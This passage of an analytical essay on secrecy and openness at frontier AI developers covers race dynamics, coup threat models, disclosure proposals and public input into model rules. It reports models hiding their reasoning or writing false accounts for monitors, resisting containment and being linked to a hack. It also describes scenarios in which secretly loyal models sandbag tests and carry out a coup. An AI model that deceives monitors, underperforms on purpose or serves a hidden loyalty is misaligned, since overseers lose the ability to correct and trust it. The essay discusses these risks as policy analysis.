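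The mix of public and private information may combine the disadvantages of both. The leading companies can see from published scores that they are close to each other, which is when public information is most dangerous. But they can't tell from the scores whether a rival is holding back or racing ahead in private, and they would need to know that to slow down together.

The danger of a close race depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the technology improves on an existing one and progress is predictable, as is the case in much of current AI development. But a small lead in test scores has not yet won anyone the race, and rivals have often matched new models within weeks or months. In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that top AI laboratories publish their capabilities and still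 invest heavily in safety research, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. They suggest that the path of development is too uncertain for corner-cutting to be worthwhile. Heavy safety investment is weaker evidence against corner-cutting than it looks, because a company can spend a lot on safety and still release a model too early. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warn against relying too much on any single theoretical model, including theirs.

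Developers don't act as if information about capability were the main hazard. Nearly all of those in the 2025 transparency survey published capability results, which the 2013 model implies they should hide. Hiding a released model's scores would achieve little, since any rival can buy access and run the tests. The argument for hiding results therefore matters mainly for unreleased models. It has some merit there if a small lead could settle the race, but keeping those models secret also makes it harder for developers to slow down together. A company that endorsed Amodei's proposal while hiding its strongest model would give its rivals little reason to believe it had slowed down.

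## How secrecy concentrates power inside a developer

People who defend secrecy as protection against co-option assume that whoever took the system would use it worse than its developer does. That is easy to accept if the taker is a terrorist group, but secrecy also changes the developer by excluding people who might have objected. The taker should therefore be compared with a developer that few outsiders can watch. Critics say that such a developer will miss mistakes outsiders would have caught, and that its leaders could use the system for themselves without anyone noticing.

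### A few dozen judges

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He expects the first company with AGI to hide it for months while using it to build a stronger system, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government order to stop. Perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for making the system safe and checking whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and a few people from the executive branch would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously.

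That group would have to decide, for example, whether the system should always obey the company or report the company if its leaders became corrupt. It would have to judge whether a model that behaves well in tests is only pretending. It might also have to choose between the current model and a weaker one whose thinking people could monitor. Outside experts could help with the technical questions, and the company has no special authority on the moral ones.

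Kokotajlo compares the arguments he expects inside an AGI project with one from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations and concluded that it was safe. He expects the arguments about AGI to have similar stakes but fewer calculations, since no known laws predict which goals a model will acquire in training. Most faults would be harmless in the long run because someone would notice and fix them. He is most afraid of a fault that makes the system try to stop people from noticing it. One such fault could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions.

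A flaw is more likely to be found when more people look for it. If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of spotting a particular flaw, 30 reviewers have a 26% chance of finding it and 300 have a 95% chance. The real gain is smaller because reviewers share blind spots, though people outside the company probably share fewer of its blind spots. Their warning also helps only if someone inside acts on it.

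Even if the system works as intended, its owners could abuse it. In Kokotajlo's example, they need not be malicious. Leaders who took reckless risks during development might fear being put on trial if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid a trial. He also expects them to tell the president early, because a president who has already agreed to the secrecy will see a whistleblower as a traitor. VandeHei's account of the NSA vetting unreleased models in 2026 is consistent with the prediction that officials would be involved, but it is not evidence of a conspiracy.

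### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race and that somebody reckless would win it. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He also used to think the best protection against people using AGI to seize power was for good people to build it first, but he now thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse that much power.

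His point about rivals is weaker than his worry about temptation, since OpenAI's response to the Navier–Stokes rumours suggests that news can still make a competitor hurry. The worry about temptation doesn't depend on how hard anyone is competing.

He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do, scientists can study them and criticise the case for their safety, and terrorists still cannot get the weights. He suggests several commitments:

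- Once its models reach certain test scores, the company publishes its best internal results on every capability of interest.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get closely monitored access to every model the company uses internally.
- The company publishes and updates a safety case, which is a structured argument that its systems do not endanger the public.
- Employees may criticise the safety case in public without clearing their posts first.

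None of this would let anyone strip a model's safeguards or run it elsewhere. Giving researchers access is the riskiest part. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations, but unauthorised users gained access on the first day. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this risk.

A commenter under the essay objected that openness would only change who ends up with the power. If the developers told the president, the president would take control. If they told everyone and tried to set up a democratic process, the government would probably take it over, and no existing procedure can faithfully combine the wishes of all humanity. This is a good objection to the hope that openness alone will make control of AI democratic, but it does much less to weaken the argument that more reviewers find more errors.

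Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, now wants much more than openness. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways that AI much more capable than the systems of the time could let a leader seize power without needing help from people who might refuse.

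A head of government or company could concentrate power without secrecy by openly replacing staff with AI systems that put the leader's orders first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces such a plan for the whole executive branch. Officials resign and the press protests, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it.

In one scenario, a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation appears to serve its users while it builds the same loyalty into its successors. Eventually an army buys robots that these systems designed. The robots pass every security test, then carry out a coup when the chief executive gives the order. No other human needs to know about the plan, but it fails if someone discovers the loyalty in time.

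Exclusive access to a frontier model can give a few people abilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy that nobody else can match. They might hack and take over the army's robots, or use automated factories to build their own force. Secrecy makes this more dangerous because outsiders cannot prepare for abilities they have never heard of. It is not strictly necessary, though, since everyone may know about a powerful model and still be unable to counter it. If the model is also secretly loyal to its owner, the owner can hide its abilities by telling it to do badly on tests.

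Hidden loyalty is the most speculative of these. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) mentions a 2024 experiment in which researchers created "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests but misbehaved under specific conditions. The experiment showed that a model can conceal a behaviour its makers deliberately trained into it, but not that a loyalty could survive several generations of models. Forethought itself judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because people would have to do so much of the technical work. If that work were automated, those people would no longer be there to notice.

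Nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup, and the scenarios for one don't include probabilities. More than 200 ordinary coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups rarely happen in mature democracies. Even so, some protections against theft would also help a dishonest chief executive. A company afraid of spies will let few people see its training code or talk to its strongest model, which makes it easier to insert a hidden loyalty into the model.

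### Which remedies need disclosure, and to whom

Forethought would ideally make public everything that could help people notice preparations for a coup, but it accepts that some of this information would help criminals and foreign adversaries, so its proposals vary by audience. The last column below gives the route that each proposal seems most likely to block.

| What the company discloses or shares | Who receives it | Route it helps to block |
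|---|---|---|
| The rules its models should follow | Users; several outside bodies for military and AI-research models, with a redacted version for the public | Open loyalty |
| The abilities of its models, including internal ones | The public where safe; otherwise many employees, officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies | Exclusive access |
| Who uses the models, for what, and with how much computing power | Trusted outsiders, with a redacted version for the public | Exclusive access |
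| Model internals, training data and code, with the history of changes | Independent auditors | Hidden loyalty |
| Use of AI-research abilities | Employees and auditors | Hidden loyalty |
| Use of hacking abilities | People who secure critical systems, before anyone else | Exclusive access |

The remedies for hidden loyalty require disclosing the most sensitive material, but only to auditors and employees. Most of the information meant for the public would give a thief little help. So a company could guard against both coups and theft without publishing its weights or training code. Giving auditors the code creates some risk, since a spy could bribe any of them.

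Other remedies would add security against the company's own leaders. Several people would have to approve any use of a model without safeguards, even if the chief executive asked for it. Different teams would control different stages of training. The company would also compute a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store the fingerprint in several places, so that people could detect later tampering. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that someone had trained into the model earlier.

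Auditors may fail if the company's AI is much better at hiding loyalties than theirs is at finding them. A determined leader could also dismantle the safeguards. Forethought replies that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that others would resist the removal of a safeguard they relied on. This reply works only if those others find out about the removal. If a company can quietly reduce its auditors' access, the audit protects the public much less than it appears to.

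### Does secrecy corrupt institutions?

The worry that secrecy harms the people who practice it is much older than the current AI industry. Kantrowitz (1989) took the title of *The Weapon of Openness* from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had called openness a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions" and argued that in a long peacetime rivalry, openness about technology strengthens a democracy more than it helps the democracy's adversaries.

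Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished errors", which powerful people protect because they serve their prestige, politics or finances. In open science a critic can attack a cherished error at a meeting or in a journal, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political battle that the more powerful side wins. A developer's claim that its flagship model is safe could easily become a cherished error, since admitting a mistake might delay a product worth billions.

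Kantrowitz also argued that secrecy leads to corruption. People inside a secret organisation see colleagues use secrecy to hide waste or win promotion, notice that nobody punishes them, and start to do the same. Because this takes time to spread, a new organisation can work well in secret during a crisis, while its recruits still have the habits of the open institutions they came from. Kantrowitz thought this explained the success of America's wartime science. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with a long-established secrecy system.

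Kantrowitz gave few examples and no measurements, but other writers supply more cases. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of official secrecy, needless secrecy about radioactive fallout probably lost the US Atomic Energy Commission much of the public's trust. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reviews a book in which the US senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that secrecy had stopped the American government from accurately assessing the Soviet Union. These cases show that secrecy can do harm. To conclude that lasting secrecy is worse than a short spell of it, Kantrowitz would also need evidence that the harm keeps growing, with bodies such as the NSA getting worse each decade.

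Openness can also expose a weakness. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Aftergood (2006) reports the scholar Kristin Lord's argument that information about military capabilities may encourage the strong to attack the weak. Kantrowitz partly agreed. He wanted to keep secret the positions of submarines and the design of decoys that help warheads get past missile defences. But he wanted open research into the science behind the decoys, separate from the classified work, so that the public could judge whether missile defence was feasible. By the same reasoning, researchers could openly study how to detect hidden loyalties without access to any company's weights.

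Private companies are perhaps the most awkward case for his theory, because they routinely develop products in secret and many do very well. But customers eventually test those products and can stop buying bad ones. Customers never test a model that a company uses only internally, so his theory applies best to AI that is never released.

### The unreleased models of late 2026

By November 2026, some people inside the leading companies wanted to keep their best models internal for good. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. In internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a false account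 of it for the people monitoring them. Staff and outside researchers were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. It added that it might slow down even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

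The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are presumably more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show how common these fears are. But Anthropic's reply concedes that a model can do harm from inside a company. Mills writes that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Internal models are not necessarily secure, either. AI Frontiers recounts that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

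The public knows that the stronger models exist and has seen some of what they can do, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude, so this is not yet the secret project that Kokotajlo described. In 2025 he guessed that a new frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. With Mythos Preview, the delay was six weeks. The more serious secrecy now concerns safety, since outsiders learned from anonymous employees, rather than a published safety case, that staff doubted whether they could control the models.

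The gap between internal and public models could well grow. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) argues that a release takes a lot of work on safeguards, legal review and features that the company's own researchers don't need, and that each impressive release may provoke the government or the public. Revenue from today's customers also matters less to a company that expects to profit far more from reaching superintelligence first. AI Frontiers adds that a company has little reason to sell rivals a tool that speeds up its own research.

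AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes figures that Dwarkesh Patel took from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. Anthropic's staff and systems reportedly account for about a third of Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. The fund also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude.

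### Patel's release requirement

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, had just proposed that companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help develop a better one. Patel, who hosts a popular podcast, wants to add the condition that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. The company could take as long as it wanted to work on safeguards before release, and the public version might refuse to do frontier AI research. Brinton had suggested a similar rule a week earlier in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*.

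Patel hopes the rule would let companies learn from problems in public use, alert governments to what is coming, weaken the race and prevent an extreme concentration of power. The rule would certainly make it harder for a company to build several generations of AI that nobody outside the company had seen. That would obstruct the exclusive-access route Forethought describes and, to a lesser extent, the hidden-loyalty route.

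Patel argues that if a model is too risky to release because the public might misuse it, it is far too risky to use in building its successor. If a company's monitors cannot catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon, he says, they cannot catch it sabotaging the training of the next model either.

Patel's reply is right about some dangers and wrong about others. Suppose a model behaves well, but its safeguards fail once in every million attempts to get help with a weapon. About ten attempts will succeed if the public makes 10 million, but none will if the only users are a few hundred vetted researchers who never try. Such a model could be too dangerous to sell and still reasonably safe to use in the company's own research. But careful users provide little protection if the danger comes from the model itself, because it deceives its monitors or escapes its restrictions. The concerns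 that Mills reports are largely of this kind, so Patel's reply applies well to the models that companies are arguing about.

Distillation is a stronger objection, because rivals could train on a model's outputs for 90 days before its developer was allowed to use it in research. The best open-weight models are about three to seven months behind the best public closed ones, so 90 days is a large part of that lead. If the model refused to do AI research, rivals couldn't use it directly for that purpose, but they could still copy its general skill at coding or reasoning. The rule adds to this risk only for models that the company would otherwise have kept to itself. Whether a smaller lead is bad depends on whether one worries more about a foreign rival or about a single company with abilities nobody can match.

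The rule would make stealing model weights more attractive, though it would not require anyone to publish them. A spy who copied a model on its first day could use it for AI research immediately, while the developer would have to wait. A public release can also mean hosting the model with outside cloud companies, which gives thieves more places to steal it from.

AdamYedidia found the proposal very convincing overall, but is less sure that a trouble-free 90-day release would be strong evidence that a model could safely build its successor. If the public version refuses to do AI research, the trial doesn't test the activity that matters most. A secretly loyal model could also behave perfectly for the full 90 days.

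Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that the incentives would be too perverse. One likely problem is that the 90 days start at release, so a company eager to use a new model would have a reason to release it before the safeguards were ready. Another is that outsiders can see whether a model is on sale but not whether the company's researchers are already using it, so enforcing the rule would require embedded evaluators, whistleblowers or some other source of inside information.

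It also would not slow progress much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's version in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted delayed it by 37 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls that wait inadequate. A 90-day rule with time to prepare a release would presumably cause a longer delay, but probably not the years that the AI Futures Project thinks are necessary.

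The main benefit of Patel's rule would therefore be letting outsiders see what a company had built. Kokotajlo's 10,000 monitored researchers could provide much of that benefit with less risk of misuse and distillation, and they could examine a model too dangerous to sell. They could also test how the model behaves when doing AI research, which a public version might refuse to do. But the company would probably choose the researchers and could expel those it disliked, whereas under Patel's rule anyone could try the model and publish what they found.

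## Whether people need to see inside a system to have a say over it

The rules that Patel and Kokotajlo propose would help outsiders catch a company's errors and abuses. Another objection to secrecy would stand even if there were nothing to catch. It holds that people should have some influence over decisions that affect them this much, and that they can't have it if they don't know what is going on. The argument has three premises:

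1. People subject to great power should have a say in how its holders use it.
2. Having a say requires enough information to form a judgement and press it.
3. AI developers' current secrecy withholds that information.

If all three premises are true, a developer's secrecy wrongs the public even if its models work perfectly. But the premises are most familiar as claims about governments, and they may not apply to private companies.

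### Do companies owe the public a say?

In a democracy, officials act on citizens' behalf. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska compares citizens to someone who appoints an agent and may therefore ask what the agent is doing. She quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that government business is the citizens' own business, conducted in their name. This argument does not extend to OpenAI and Anthropic, because they do not act in the public's name. Affecting people does not by itself give them a right to see inside a company, just as a bakery's customers have no right to its recipes.

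So the case against AI companies has to rest on how much power they hold. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that AI systems "already govern" because they rank speech, filter job applicants and sort claims. Abiri draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who describes such systems as "automatic authorities" that largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. Lazar concludes that whoever designs and deploys these systems owes the public an explanation good enough for a reasonable person to tell whether the power exercised over them is legitimate.

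The first premise seems to apply to a private company to the extent that people can't avoid its power. The companies' defenders can reply that nobody has to use their products, which is a good answer to someone who dislikes a chatbot's manner and can switch to another. But a family can't switch if its housing office chose the model, and a hospital can't opt out when a criminal uses one to attack it. The premise also doesn't require people to decide directly how AI is built. Airline passengers elect the legislators who regulate aircraft design, and a say over AI could work the same way.

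Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief that someone holds power rightfully. A useful, well-behaved system can still lack legitimacy. Social media gave billions of people new ways to publish, but many came to ask why a few firms should set the rules for public speech. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board that reviews the company's decisions about posts and publishes its reasons, rather like a court. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't explain why the company should hold that power.

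This account explains why secrecy provokes resistance better than it explains why secrecy is wrong. Research on procedural justice, which Abiri cites, finds that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authorities explain them clearly. A company could use that finding to win acceptance for a bad decision, since people can believe they have had a fair say when they have not.

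### How much do people need to know?

Voters choose governments without reading the minutes of Cabinet meetings, so people can have a say without complete information. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) starts from the idea that people are not bound by collective decisions unless they have meaningfully consented, and that consent is not real if someone has inappropriately withheld relevant facts. On this view, whether secrecy undermines consent depends largely on which facts are relevant.

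Chinen discusses the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The government claimed, partly on the basis of classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had links to the terrorists who had attacked the US. Congress and the public vigorously debated both claims, which turned out to be false. People had plenty of chances to speak, but could not check the facts that mattered most. The public is in a similar position when a company announces that a model is too dangerous to sell but safe enough to use internally.

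What people need depends on what they are trying to judge:

| Question | Information needed | Does someone have to see inside? |
|---|---|---|
| What values should a model follow? | The intended values, with examples of hard cases | No |
| Is the risk acceptable? | What the model can do, what could go wrong and how sure the developer is | Not to decide, though someone must check the facts |
| Should a company use an unreleased model in its own research? | That the model exists, what it can do and what the company uses it for | Not to decide, though someone must check the facts |
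| Did a model treat this person fairly? | The reasons for the decision, and tests with details changed | Often not |
| Did the developer train the model as promised? | Training records and thorough tests | Yes |

Few of these questions require ordinary people to inspect anything themselves. Abiri likewise does not ask that every output be open to detailed examination. Where a company can't explain each decision, Abiri would accept stable published principles for the whole system, short, plain-language letters when a decision has serious consequences, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

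The third premise, about what companies currently withhold, is true of only some of this information. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about the values they want their models to have. But most developers release models without publishing the results of risk tests, and nobody outside a company can reliably tell what it is running internally. The argument from exclusion is therefore strongest as a complaint about hidden risks and unreleased models, and gives much less support to demands for model weights.

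### Could a developer defend its secrecy in public?

Philosophers have long used publicity to test whether the powerful are treating people justly. The best-known version is in the second appendix to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant held that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", where a maxim is the principle behind an action. In one of his examples, a large state acts on the principle that it may absorb a small state that divides its territory. If it announced this principle, small states would unite against it, which Kant took as a sign that the principle is unjust.

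A principle passes this test if it could be made public without defeating its purpose, even if nobody has published it, so the test allows actual secrets. A developer can announce that it hides its weights from thieves without making them easier to steal. But if a developer hides the contents of its training data so that authors won't find out it copied their books, announcing that would bring the lawsuits it wanted to avoid.

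The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) raises two problems with Kant's test. First, the result depends on how generally the principle is stated. "We hide our data from authors who might sue" fails, but "we withhold information to protect legitimate business interests" passes, even though a company could use it to describe the same act. Second, it is unclear why a plan that publicity would ruin must be unjust. A police raid on the mafia would fail if its date were announced, but the raid would still be fair. The philosopher David Luban suggests looking at why publicity would defeat the plan. Authors who sue over copying have a justifiable complaint, unlike gangsters who flee a raid.

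Luban's suggestion makes Kant's test more useful, but the test still becomes easier to pass as the powerful become stronger, which may be its worst problem when applied to AI. A state that nobody can resist could announce its plan to absorb its neighbours and then carry it out. Similarly, a company far enough ahead of everyone else could publish a plan to take control and still pass the test.

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view from Kant. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by their effects on everyone's happiness, and in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he argued that an action that would be wrong if done openly can be right if done in secret. A rare lie might do some good, for example, but if people generally thought such lies acceptable, they would tell too many. Sidgwick added that this doctrine should stay fairly secret. Sutskever's 2016 email shows a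 trace of this thinking, since he privately treated OpenAI's openness as partly a way to attract recruits.

Bernard Williams attacked rule by an enlightened few in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). He argued that a utilitarian elite governing people who do not share its outlook must either ignore what they want from government or arrange for them to want nothing that conflicts with its plans. He called this "inherently manipulative" and thought that sustaining it would very probably take coercion or severe political restrictions. It reminded him of colonial administrators, and in later work with the economist Amartya Sen he named it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor.

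Williams's objection applies to some corporate secrets much better than to others. A company that hides its weights need not be manipulating anyone. But suppose a company trained a model to nudge users towards its own idea of a good life while telling them the model only followed their instructions. The company would be managing people by a theory they had never heard of, which is very close to what Williams describes.

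John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he wanted everyone to know the rules of their society's institutions, to know that everyone else knows them, and so on. On the Encyclopedia's reading, people must also be able to find out what the principles require of them and whether others are complying. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions rather than products, but his conditions are still a useful standard for the documents in which developers set out a model's values. Publishing such a document meets the first condition. But a rule such as "be helpful" is too vague for anyone to know what it requires in a hard case. Compliance is even harder to check, because developers train their models out of public view.

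Against Rawls, the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice sometimes requires only an honest effort, which nobody can measure. If a husband refuses to wash up because of his bad back, only he knows whether it hurts enough to excuse him, yet couples should clearly still try to share housework fairly. One reply on Rawls's behalf is that good faith is enough when a principle places a small burden on people compared with the good it does, and that checking matters more as the burden grows. By the same reasoning, the public could take a developer's word about a model's tone but should want proof that the developer is keeping a promise on which many lives depend.

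### Secrets that people have agreed to

Some policies stop working once everyone can examine them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed a way for democracies to handle this in *Democratic Secrecy*, an essay first published in 1999 (Thompson, 2004). He argues that a secret must be necessary and that officials must decide openly to keep it, so that citizens can debate whether it should be kept without seeing what it contains. The US government long failed the second condition. Thompson notes that even its criteria for classifying information were secret until shortly before he wrote.

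Mokrosinska gives a reason to think such agreement can be real. A law binds people because of the procedure that produced it, even though most of them have never read its details. If so, citizens can authorise rules for keeping secrets without knowing the secrets. She borrows a distinction between shallow and deep secrets from Thompson and the political theorist Amy Gutmann. A secret is shallow if people know that officials are withholding something, such as the details of a programme for watching terrorism suspects, and deep if they have no idea that there is anything to ask about. Mokrosinska argues that a government has no authority to impose a deep secret, because it can't ask people to respect a restriction they have never heard of.

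AI developers' secrets do very differently on this test:

| What the developer hides | Is secrecy necessary? | Do people know that something is hidden? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the most capable models | Yes, against thieves | Yes | Passes, if people who answer to the public approve |
| Details of a dangerous ability | Often, for a time | Only if the developer announces it | Can pass for a limited time |
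| The existence and general abilities of an unreleased model | Rarely | Often not | Usually fails |
| The values a model is to follow | No | Not if the developer publishes a false or partial account | Fails |

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview turned a deep secret, which the public did not know existed, into a shallow one, whose details remained hidden. The joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic did the same for the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. The public did not need the technical details in either case to start arguing about what the companies should do next.

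Companies have the weakest excuse for hiding a system's values, because knowing them is of almost no use to a thief, and users who don't know them can't take them into account. A company might reasonably hide the exact wording that triggers a filter, but it could still publish that the filter exists and what it is for.

Thompson's test is harder for a company to pass than the table suggests. Anthropic openly withholds Claude's weights, but it made that decision itself, without letting the public take part. To pass in full, the company would need approval from someone who answers to the public, such as a legislature that decided which kinds of information developers may withhold and for how long. Most people would probably agree to keep the weights of the most dangerous models secret, so the company would lose little by seeking approval.

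The condition that a secret be necessary is also easy to stretch. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska describes how the British government refused to release the minutes of Cabinet discussions about the Iraq war, using a veto that the law reserves for exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner, who oversees such requests, objected that the most important discussions would always count as exceptional. More generally, Mokrosinska worries that each new threat gives officials a reason to relax the condition again. AI developers have such reasons unusually often, since almost every frontier model is in some respect the most dangerous one yet.

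A time limit on secrecy would help. Mokrosinska suggests retrospective disclosure, in which officials answer for a secret once it is no longer sensitive. Cabinet minutes in the British case might have stayed closed for 30 years. Most AI secrets stop being sensitive much sooner, because open-weight models catch up within months. A developer could probably publish its private safety assessments of a model within a year or two, with any working attacks removed. People could then see whether the secrecy had been necessary while the executives who chose it were still in their jobs.

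### Asking the public to write the rules

People without technical training can judge a model's values more easily than any other part of its design. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* points out that a company can disclose these values in plain language. Bostrom likewise thought it desirable for outsiders to supervise a project's plans and goals. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude since 2023, and OpenAI its Model Spec since 2024. Anyone can read these documents and object to them, but each company decides what goes into its own.

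In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways to involve the public in decisions about technology, to let members of the public write a constitution for an AI model. Anthropic already used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible answers against written principles and training rewards the answers that follow them better. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the method appealed to the organisation because people can write and understand such principles, which makes democratic oversight easier than with other training methods.

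For their experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The invitation, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

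The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand, and were left with 275. They then used the votes to sort participants into two groups with different opinions. A statement's score was the share of the first group likely to agree with it multiplied by the same share for the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The aim was to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose group A makes up 80% of the participants and group B the other 20%. If 95% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement, 88% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.57. If 87% of each group agree with another statement, its overall support is slightly lower but its score is 0.76. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the second statement would get into the constitution.

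The team turned the winning statements into 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own constitution, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). Anthropic found that roughly half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described what a model should do, rather than what to avoid, more often than Anthropic's did.

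The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively, where the other model might refuse to answer.

A developer can train a working model on rules that the public helped write without making it noticeably less capable, which removes one practical excuse for leaving the public out. It is less clear whether the model did what the public wanted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of how well a model follows its constitution. Lower bias is a good result, but a model could score well on a bias test and still fail to follow half of its rules.

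The organisers also limited what the public could decide. They dropped a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a change to the constitution could not give the model that ability. They counted 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution and added the highest-scoring public statements to the public's version until it had the same number. They had practical reasons for both choices, since the training method had been built for a document of that kind. But participants could only choose how a chatbot should answer, not whether Anthropic should build a stronger one or when it should release it.

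Favouring consensus also had a drawback. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off, so more than half of the statements failed, necessarily including any rule on which the two groups seriously disagreed. This protects minorities from the majority, but it also means that the public had least influence on the questions that divide it most, which are left to the developer's own judgement.

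### Later exercises

OpenAI tried a different approach in its collective alignment project, which it published in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from around the world compared possible model responses to contested requests. OpenAI then checked their preferences against the Model Spec and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and declined or put off other changes.

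Comparing finished answers can reveal disagreements that voting on general rules would miss. Almost everyone agrees that an AI should be fair and honest, but people may disagree about which of two answers is fairer. The project also contributed to the document that guides OpenAI's products, whereas the 2023 experiment produced a research model, though Anthropic later used one principle from that experiment, on disability rights, to train Claude 3. In both cases the company decided which of the public's suggestions to accept.

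Anthropic (2026) has since put much broader questions to many more people, surveying nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 for a series called the Anthropic Public Record. When asked for their top three hopes for AI, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, 36% chose helping people with disabilities, and only 23% chose technological progress in general. A survey of this size gives a reliable picture of what Americans want. But telling a company their hopes gives people much less say than voting on its rules, and it doesn't commit the company to doing anything.

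### What the participants could not check

Participants in these exercises were well placed to judge values and priorities. They didn't need to know how a neural network works to decide whether a chatbot should give balanced answers on politics. But they were much less able to find out whether their input changed anything.

In the 2023 experiment, participants' input passed through two stages. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code that turned them into a constitution, so anyone with some programming skill can check the first stage. The second stage, from the constitution to the model, took place inside Anthropic, and participants had to trust the results reported by the paper's seven authors, five of whom worked for the company.

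People can partly check a public model themselves by asking it questions. Their chance of catching a violation depends on how often the model breaks its rules. If it does so in one conversation in ten, a user who has 30 conversations has a 96% chance of catching it. If it does so in one conversation in a thousand, the same user has a 3% chance, and would need about 3,000 conversations to reach 95%. Outside testing would expose a chatbot that regularly took sides in politics, but would probably miss one that did so only in the last week of an election. Outside testing can't reveal anything about a model that the company uses only internally.

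People can have a say about a model's values without seeing inside it, but they can't be sure the company has listened unless someone they trust looks inside. To check for rare and dangerous behaviour, that person needs access to the model and the records of its training.

### The case for leaving it to others

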